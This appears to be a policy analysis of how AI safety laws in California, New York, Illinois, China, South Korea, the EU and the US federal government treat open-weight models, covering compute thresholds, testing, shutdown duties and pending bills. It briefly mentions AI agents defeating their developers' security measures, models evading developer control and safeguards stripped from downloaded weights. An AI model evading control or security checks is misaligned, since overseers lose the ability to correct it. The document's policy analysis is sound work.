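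For most open-weight developers today, the compute test matters more than the revenue test. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of Kimi K3's size would reach 10^26 operations at about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier K2.5 on about 30 trillion. Reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning also count towards the total, so the token count alone can't show whether K3 passes the threshold, but K3 is probably outside SB 53 altogether, whatever Moonshot earns.

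SB 53 also does not cover people who modify an open-weight model. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they used the 10^26 operations themselves, and stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of that. The law has no equivalent of the European Commission's one-third rule for modifiers.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes further kinds of misuse. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, and the model must have contributed in one of three ways:

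- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A criminal who directs an open-weight model step by step through a break-in is exercising oversight, so even a very costly attack of that kind seems to fall outside the definition. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles a marginal-risk test, but it compares a model only with sources such as books and websites, not with other models. A developer therefore can't justify a release by showing that an earlier open-weight model gives the same dangerous answers.

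Incidents are also harder to report once a model's weights are public. Theft of the weights counts as a critical incident if it leads to death or injury, but people can download public weights without stealing them. A developer must still report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it has no logs from other people's computers and may learn of the harm from the news at the same time as the state does.

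The narrow definitions also benefit closed-model developers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI break-in of summer 2026, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than 100 million dollars on computing power to train frontier models, a test that would have covered well-funded start-ups. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and a revenue test of 500 million dollars replaced the spending test. The change gave companies similar rules in both states, but it made the law less suited to preventing misuse, because a developer's spending on training is a better indicator of its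 model's likely capability than its revenue is.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces most of its core duties to the other two states. Its revenue threshold is also 500 million dollars (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

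Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit could be especially useful for an open-weight developer, whose main precautions all come before publication. But the law doesn't require one from a start-up with little revenue, and a company that has just qualified could publish its weights before its first audit is due.

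California also considered an audit requirement. According to one Assembly analysis of SB 53, it would have started only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require audits. Another Assembly analysis calls the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by technology companies.

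California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the open-source community among the groups whose views the department must consider. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

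### Control tests and the history of SB 1047

SB 53 succeeded a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for some of what happened to their weights after publication. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars of computing power to train. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least 500 million dollars of damage. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and they would have had to be able to shut their models down.

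The shutdown duty caused the first dispute over open weights. The original bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's possession or control. Many open-source developers thought this required them to build a kill switch into every downloaded copy. Nobody knows how to build one that the holder of the weights can't remove, so on that reading the bill would have banned the release of large open-weight models.

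Wiener amended the definition to cover only models and derivatives under the developer's own control. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the models that open-source users download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The amended clause amounted to an exemption for open-weight models, though it never mentioned openness, because it freed developers from a duty they couldn't perform on other people's machines. It also left nobody with a duty to be able to stop the copies on those machines.

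The rules for derivative models were harder to fix. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a fine-tuned version, or the model combined with other software. The early drafts made the original developer answerable for derivatives without a clear limit on how much someone else could change them. Critics objected that this was like holding an engine maker liable for every vehicle that contained one of its engines. Amendments added a limit. Under the final bill, anyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than 10 million dollars fine-tuning a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Otherwise the model remained a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it didn't cause critical harm.

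This protected start-ups that fine-tune other companies' models, but it did little for the companies that publish those models, because removing a model's refusal training costs far less than 10 million dollars. Before publishing a model, a developer would have had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. If it could cause mass casualties, the developer could hardly have claimed to have taken reasonable care in releasing the weights.

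Supporters of the bill thought that was the right result. They pointed out that reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard and doesn't require developers to guarantee anyone's behaviour. Wiener had substituted it in August for a stricter demand for "reasonable assurance". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued the same month that developers would hold models back rather than accept liability for strangers' modifications, and that university researchers would suffer most. Both predictions are plausible, and both could be true. A rule that keeps a dangerous model private also keeps it from people who would have used it well, so the dispute depends on how often developers would withhold safe models. There is no evidence on that because the bill never became law.

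Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objections were that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not base the veto on harm to open source. The law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models, and it imposes its main duties only on the companies with the most revenue.

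SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the clauses on derivatives. It also dropped the annual audits, which would have begun in January 2026 under the California Legislature's text of SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to disclose their own safety plans and follow them. These plans must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so open-weight developers need not protect files they have already published. Developers can largely decide for themselves whether their plans address the removal of safeguards after publication.

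### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. The resulting report appeared on 18 November. The recommendations listed in the official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), make no separate provision for open-weight models, but they would affect open and closed developers very differently.

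The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. An open-weight developer can meet such requirements before publication as well as a closed one can. If a bill keeps the word "all", it would also close the gap that leaves out well-funded companies with little revenue.

The recommendations on shutdown raise the same problem that arose in 2024. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A company can obey that order on its own servers. The state could perhaps direct cloud companies in California to stop running a published model, but it could not stop someone from running a downloaded copy abroad. The legislature would have to choose between limiting the duty to models the developer controls,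 as Wiener did, and requiring developers to show before release that nobody will need to shut the model down. The first choice exempts open weights from the duty once they are published, and the second might prevent the most capable models from being published.

A bill followed within weeks. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature, starting in January, on the recommendations. On 7 December Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would add evaluators embedded in the companies and an emergency shutdown power to SB 53. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. A model of K3's size would then reach the threshold with a tenth as many training tokens, bringing the leading open-weight developers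 within range of California law for the first time.

### Publication tests in export law

Export controls are an older kind of misuse rule, meant to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The control did not apply to "published" weights.

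That word comes from a general doctrine in American export law. The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to most technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for instance by posting it on an open website. Encryption software has its own rules. The exemption exists partly because requiring a licence to publish information may violate the constitutional right to free speech, and partly because a government gains little by controlling what anyone can already read.

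Under the 2025 rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one laboratory in a restricted country. But if the company had posted the same file on a public website, the doctrine would have let that laboratory and anyone else download it without a licence. The practical argument for the doctrine also applies only after publication, because until then the weights are secret and the government could still prevent the transfer.

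The Commerce Department had considered this and judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, noting that the best of them were less capable than the best closed models. The exclusion also made little practical difference at the time. The largest known training run for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so no known open-weight model would have needed a licence even without the exclusion. The department could have revisited its judgement as open models improved, but on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it. Its stated objections were to the burden on American companies and the offence to allied countries, not to the treatment of open weights.

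### Service tests in China

The most capable open-weight models come from China, where the main rules on generative AI apply to services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

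As the operator of its own chatbot in China, Moonshot must therefore act against illegal content, use lawfully obtained training data and handle complaints. If a service could influence public opinion, its operator must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Posting K3's weights on Hugging Face does not count as offering a service under the measures, so it adds no duties under them. A company in Shanghai that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them becomes a provider, while a factory that uses K3 only for its own engineers does not.

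A service test has an advantage for open weights because it makes whoever runs the model responsible for filtering and monitoring, which they are able to do. It doesn't cover someone who downloads K3 and misuses it at home; only criminal law applies to that person. It also does nothing for people outside China. A foreign government worried about Chinese open-weight models can't count on these measures to make Moonshot test its weights before release.

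A 2024 Chinese technical standard called for providers that build on another company's foundation model to choose one registered with the authorities. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to build public services on its weights therefore has a reason to register the model, even if it wouldn't otherwise have to.

A model AI law from a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes explicit exemptions. People who share parts of the code for AI development free of charge, and clearly explain the functions and safety risks, would be free from liability. Those who release a whole AI system in this way could have their liability reduced or removed if they prove that they have a compliance system meeting national standards and have taken suitable safety measures. The proposal has no legal force, but its design is better than the EU's for limiting misuse because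 it would require developers of whole systems to show that they had taken precautions, while the EU exemption depends on the licence and publication of the weights.

### South Korea's combination of tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, exempts AI used solely for national defence or security but has no exemption for open source. It covers companies that develop and supply AI as well as those that build it into products, so a developer can't avoid the act by leaving the service to others. The duties to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life start at 10^26 operations, as in California. The implementing decree adds further conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology. Most open-weight models are therefore likely to be outside these duties for the same reason they are outside SB 53.

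Foreign developers need a representative in South Korea only if they had total revenue of at least one trillion won in the previous year, sold at least ten billion won of AI services, or had a million Korean users a day. A developer that gives its weights away and lets Korean companies host them can stay below all three thresholds even if its model is widely used in the country. In the EU, such a developer avoids appointing a representative by choosing a qualifying licence. South Korea's thresholds apply regardless of licence, so small foreign developers of closed models are also exempt.

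## The 2026 federal testing exemption in the United States and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test AI models before release. Since June 2026 it has had a voluntary testing programme, and in August the White House reportedly exempted American open-weight models from it. The exemption followed a public dispute set off by Kimi K3, in which more than 200 companies and organisations defended open weights and Anthropic asked for compulsory testing of both open and closed models. Several bills in Congress would make testing or risk assessment compulsory, but none has passed.

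### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Until that spring, his administration had mostly dismissed warnings about national security risks from AI and focused on overriding state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

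Besides its voluntary programme of up to 30 days' access before release, the order sets up a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The announcement also describes a project to add independent assessment and published criteria for the programme's trusted partners. Secrecy is workable for a large company that already has staff with security clearances, but it would be awkward for an open-weight project with contributors in several countries. This is one practical reason for treating open models differently.

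### The July letter

Within days of K3's launch, there were reports that parts of the administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes the expected restrictions as a response to security risks and to the growing popularity of Chinese models. On 24 July, before K3's weights were released, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against such restrictions.

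The list of signatories soon grew from 77 to about 270. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Amazon, Intel, Siemens and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. OpenAI's signature was surprising because, days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as an opponent of open models.

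The signatories first argue that open models increase competition. A start-up or university can build on an open model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task, and because many companies can host and adapt the same model, cloud providers and chipmakers also have to compete. The signatories also argue that open models give customers more control. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data there, can adapt the model to its work, and doesn't depend on one supplier. A hospital, for instance, could keep using the exact version it had tested after the developer replaced it.

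The letter acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Hugging Face's experience in July, when closed models refused to process its forensic data, supports this. The signatories add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

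The letter asks for more computing power for researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". It doesn't ask the government to exempt open models from testing, and it lists rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, among the advantages of openness. The exemption the White House described eleven days later went further than the letter's requests.

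### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post, denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights hardly matter for this, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. He also worries that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open-weight models may pose more of these risks than closed ones because safeguards are hard to apply, nobody can monitor use, and the developer can't withdraw a release.

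Amodei nevertheless rejects a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, on the ground that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three measures instead:

- tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's
- compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks

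The testing rule could exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The rule would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them.

He disagrees with the letter most sharply about defence. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a countermeasure takes years to develop and distribute. In that case, giving attackers and defenders the same model favours the attackers. The comparison with open-source software also has a weakness here. Volunteers who find a flaw in a program can protect everyone who installs the fix, but if they find that a published model can help design a weapon, they can warn people but can't remove that ability from an attacker's copy.

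Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but it can do so only in part. A test can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on how quickly hospitals and water companies install fixes. The same test would also have different consequences for open and closed developers. The developer of a closed model that fails can still sell it with filters and account checks. The publisher of an open model can't count on these safeguards, so an honest examiner would have to judge the model with its refusal training removed. Amodei points to early research on modular training, by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio, as a possible way to make open models safer.

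### Commercial interests

The letter's signatories include Nvidia, which profits from chip sales; many cloud companies that rent out computing power for open models; and start-ups that would otherwise pay a closed laboratory for each request. Others, such as Meta and Mistral, publish weights themselves. These interests explain why a chipmaker organised the letter, but they don't make its arguments wrong.

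Anthropic has released no open-weight model and depends on selling access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that the same is true of Google and OpenAI, which signed anyway. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Of Amodei's three measures, action against distillation would protect the company's revenue most directly, because competitors want to train on its models' output. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, is among those who warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Masnick (2026) was blunter, saying in the headline of a critique that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

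*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes a middle position. It finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricted access may favour large companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. It favours basing rules on capability and enforceable controls.

In October, Anthropic faced nearly the opposite criticism after POLITICO published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The two criticisms are compatible, since a company could want strict rules for its competitors and lenient ones for itself. But compulsory testing of "open and closed" models would burden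 Anthropic too, and sooner, because its models usually reach a given capability first.

### What the August framework exempted

On 4 August, White House officials showed technology companies a framework for carrying out the June order. They didn't publish it and reportedly had no plans to. The public accounts of it come from unnamed people familiar with it and differ in two respects.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three such people who said that the review would not apply to open-weight models, without limiting this to American ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies, which could suggest that foreign ones have to be reviewed. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the fullest account of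 the scope, makes that unlikely, because it reports that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. On that reading, an American open-weight model is exempt because it is open, and K3 would be exempt even if Moonshot had kept it closed.

The reports also differ on whether the exemption is permanent. Xinhua, which draws on American press reports, says open-weight models may have to undergo review later if they make a breakthrough in capability. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no such condition. If it exists, the exemption depends on open models being less capable than closed ones and should end when an open model catches up. But companies can't plan for a condition they haven't seen, and even the developers of closed models may disagree with the White House about what counts as state of the art.

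The programme is voluntary, so the exemption removes no legal duty, but it still has practical value. Some industry representatives told reporters that releasing a model without the review would be risky, and people familiar with the framework expected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would in effect have to take part. The exemption spares open-weight developers that pressure and a delay of up to a month.

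One reasonable argument for the exemption is that testing staff are scarce. The best closed models are ahead of open ones, so by the time an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, the government has probably tested a closed model that can do the same. In early December, the leading American open-weight model was about six months behind. Testers could use those months to work on new capabilities, and defenders could use them to fix vulnerabilities found with the closed model.

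The earlier test covered a different product, which weakens this case. The closed model went on sale with filters and monitoring, and it could be withdrawn. Officials who found its hacking skills tolerable under those conditions have not judged the risk of letting anyone run a similar model without these safeguards. The framework also seems to miss models, open or closed, whose main danger is biological, because its trigger is cyber ability.

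### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, President Trump announced a White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say a Senate proposal for compulsory licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That approach is much stricter than a voluntary programme with 30 days of access.

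Whether open-weight developers remain exempt depends on whom the task force counts as a frontier developer. If it kept the August definition, the deadline applies only to makers of closed American models. If it defines frontier developers by capability or training compute, the deadline could also apply to an American company such as Amazon or Reflection AI once its open models are strong enough. The August framework reportedly allowed for that possibility. No public announcement has confirmed or withdrawn the exemption, so a developer that relies on it is taking a risk.

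Technology companies are still lobbying for open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them because they lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The most detailed federal text is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released seven weeks earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

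The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no exemption for open-weight models. Like California's SB 53, it has a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it adds duties based on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
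| Large | Revenue above 50 million dollars and spending of at least 1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk framework, undergo a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above 5 billion dollars and spending of at least 10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

These tests are less favorable to open-weight developers than California's. A start-up that spends $3 billion on a large open model and earns $40 million a year escapes SB 53's main duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would become a large developer in its second year, when its cumulative revenue passed $50 million. Counting expenditure closes most of that gap. The earlier draft was more generous because, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, a company needed revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer at all.

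#### Releasing weights as a modification

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a catastrophic risk assessment. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, a new feature, and releasing the weights. The definition addresses cases where a developer hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3. If K3 were above the threshold, Moonshot would owe one report at launch and another when it published the weights, and it couldn't simply reuse an assessment based on its ability to monitor every request.

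The duty has gaps, however. A developer may publish the report at the same time as the weights, and nobody has to approve it first. The report must give the results of risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller company might have no results to report. The regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, would also have to decide by regulation when a change is big enough to count.

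#### Emergency orders

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes how the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order for 90 days after a written finding of that risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

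The orders bind only frontier developers, so they wouldn't reach a cloud company running a downloaded copy of a model it didn't develop. The bill also makes these orders the only way federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which seems to rule out using another federal power against hosts for the same reason.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary must review the thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure at least every two years, considering improvements in algorithms and hardware and changes in training costs. The bill lets the under secretary "increase" the thresholds but not lower them. It also requires the under secretary to set them at levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. These two provisions conflict if cheaper training makes a model below the 10^26 compute threshold dangerous,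 and only Congress could then bring that model under the law.

The restriction would let small developers invest knowing that an official can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. It would also keep inflation alone from pushing more companies over the financial thresholds. These reasons support a one-way rule for revenue better than for compute, because prices tend to rise while the compute needed for a given capability falls. For open-weight developers whose models are still below the threshold, the rule would make a temporary exemption lasting.

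### The autumn bills

By September, members of both parties wanted something stronger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that releasing an open-source advanced system counts as deploying it, so a developer could not argue that posting files is merely publication.

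Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care again raises the question of how far a developer is responsible for what other people do to its published model, which divided supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047.

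The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). As with California's SB 1047, the effect on open weights would depend on whether the duty extended to copies on other people's machines.

By early December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws.

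Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, isn't formally a sponsor of the new one. Independent verifiers would carry out the assessments. The main change for an open-weight developer would be that the government could stop a release based on the findings.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, again with independent verifiers. Nobody can recall published weights, so an official would have a reason to be stricter with an open model than a closed one, even if the statute applies the same rules to both.

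The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined it on 19 November and then released it as a discussion draft. It is the only one with formal support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would require the models to meet government safety standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

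### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open-weight release

A strict reading of the bill supports the claim that it would, at least for frontier models. Evaluators would have to allow for the removal of safeguards, so a model with dangerous capabilities could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. The government's evaluation centre could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which no developer can do for copies on other people's machines. Liability is a further deterrent, and insurers would find the risk hard to price. If an agent built on a downloaded model broke into a hospital's network without its operator intending it, the hospital might sue the original developer, which could not have seen or stopped the attack.

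The bill's supporters have a good reply to the broad version of the claim. The bill targets frontier models, so the many smaller open models that people fine-tune and run should fall outside it. A frontier model that proved safe without its safeguards could still meet the standards and be released with open weights. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Liability for a model's "unintended actions" is also narrower than liability for misuse, because a criminal who orders an attack intends it.

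The claim is therefore too strong for open weights in general, but plausible for the most capable models. Much would depend on whether developers remain liable after someone else fine-tunes their model. Ending their liability once an outsider substantially modifies the model would leave room for open release. Without that limit, few companies would risk publishing a frontier model, even one that evaluators had passed. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they published the outline. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

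### Two open models under each rule

How these rules apply in practice depends largely on a model's size. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, as it did K2.5, the usual rule of thumb gives about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act. The table assumes roughly that figure and compares K3 with a model of 10^24 FLOP (ten billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens) that an American start-up publishes free of charge under a licence that meets the EU's conditions. The entries for the later bills are conditional because each bill's coverage depends on which models it finally counts as advanced.

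| Rule | Kimi K3 | Small open model, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties, including those for systemic risk; the exemption doesn't apply | Exempt from two documentation duties and from appointing a representative; copyright policy and training summary still required |
| California's SB 53 | Outside, below 10^26 | Outside, below 10^26 |
| Federal framework, August 2026 | Outside, as neither closed nor American | Outside, as an open-weight model |
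| FRONTIER Act, July version | Outside, below 10^26 | Outside, below 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | If covered: independent assessment, and the government could block release | Probably outside |
| MONITOR Act | If covered: approval needed before the weights are published | Probably outside |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | If covered: government testing, safety standards and liability for unintended actions | Probably outside |
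| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | If covered: publishing the weights counts as deployment | Probably outside |
| AI Kill Switch Act | If covered: Moonshot must be able to shut the model down | Probably outside |

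## How cheaper training moves capable models below legal thresholds

The small open model in the comparison above escapes almost every rule because it took only 10^24 FLOP to train. But developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute each year, while most thresholds stay fixed. On central estimates, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes a tenth of that after one to two years. A model with that capability can then fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and qualify for the open-source exemption.

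### Hardware, algorithms and distillation

A given capability gets cheaper to train when chips do more operations per dollar, when better algorithms and data reduce the operations needed, and when developers train a model on the output of a stronger one (distillation). Compute thresholds are set in operations, so cheaper chips alone don't move a model below them.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, relate investment to model performance in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Better chips improve f_h, so each dollar buys more operations and more companies can afford 10^25 of them. But a training run that takes 10^25 operations on old chips still takes 10^25 on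 new ones. Only better algorithms, which improve f_a, can reach the same performance with fewer operations.

Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years for machine-learning chips, so the price of an operation falls by about 29% a year. Gomes (2026) gives 30% in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, citing Stanford's AI Index. Algorithms have improved faster. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. Hardware alone would have cut the price about fourfold over those four years, so most of the 200-fold saving must have come from something other than hardware.

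Hardware prices matter when a legal threshold is set in dollars. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Suppose a run of that size cost $150 million and computing prices fell by 30% a year. After about 14 months, a developer could repeat the run for less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover the resulting model, however capable it was.

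Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has used. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at newer models and tentatively estimates that distillation reduces training compute several-fold if the smaller model has to match a broad range of skills. The reduction can be much larger for a single skill.

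A developer can shrink a model only so far before it loses much of its ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller ones. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also helps followers more than leaders, because it transfers abilities that a stronger model already has.

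Distillation can, in one step, transfer a capability from a larger model to a smaller one below the threshold, because the EU doesn't count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller one's total. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that smaller versions of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose. Their developers must still meet the core duties that an open licence doesn't remove.

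### How fast the compute requirement falls

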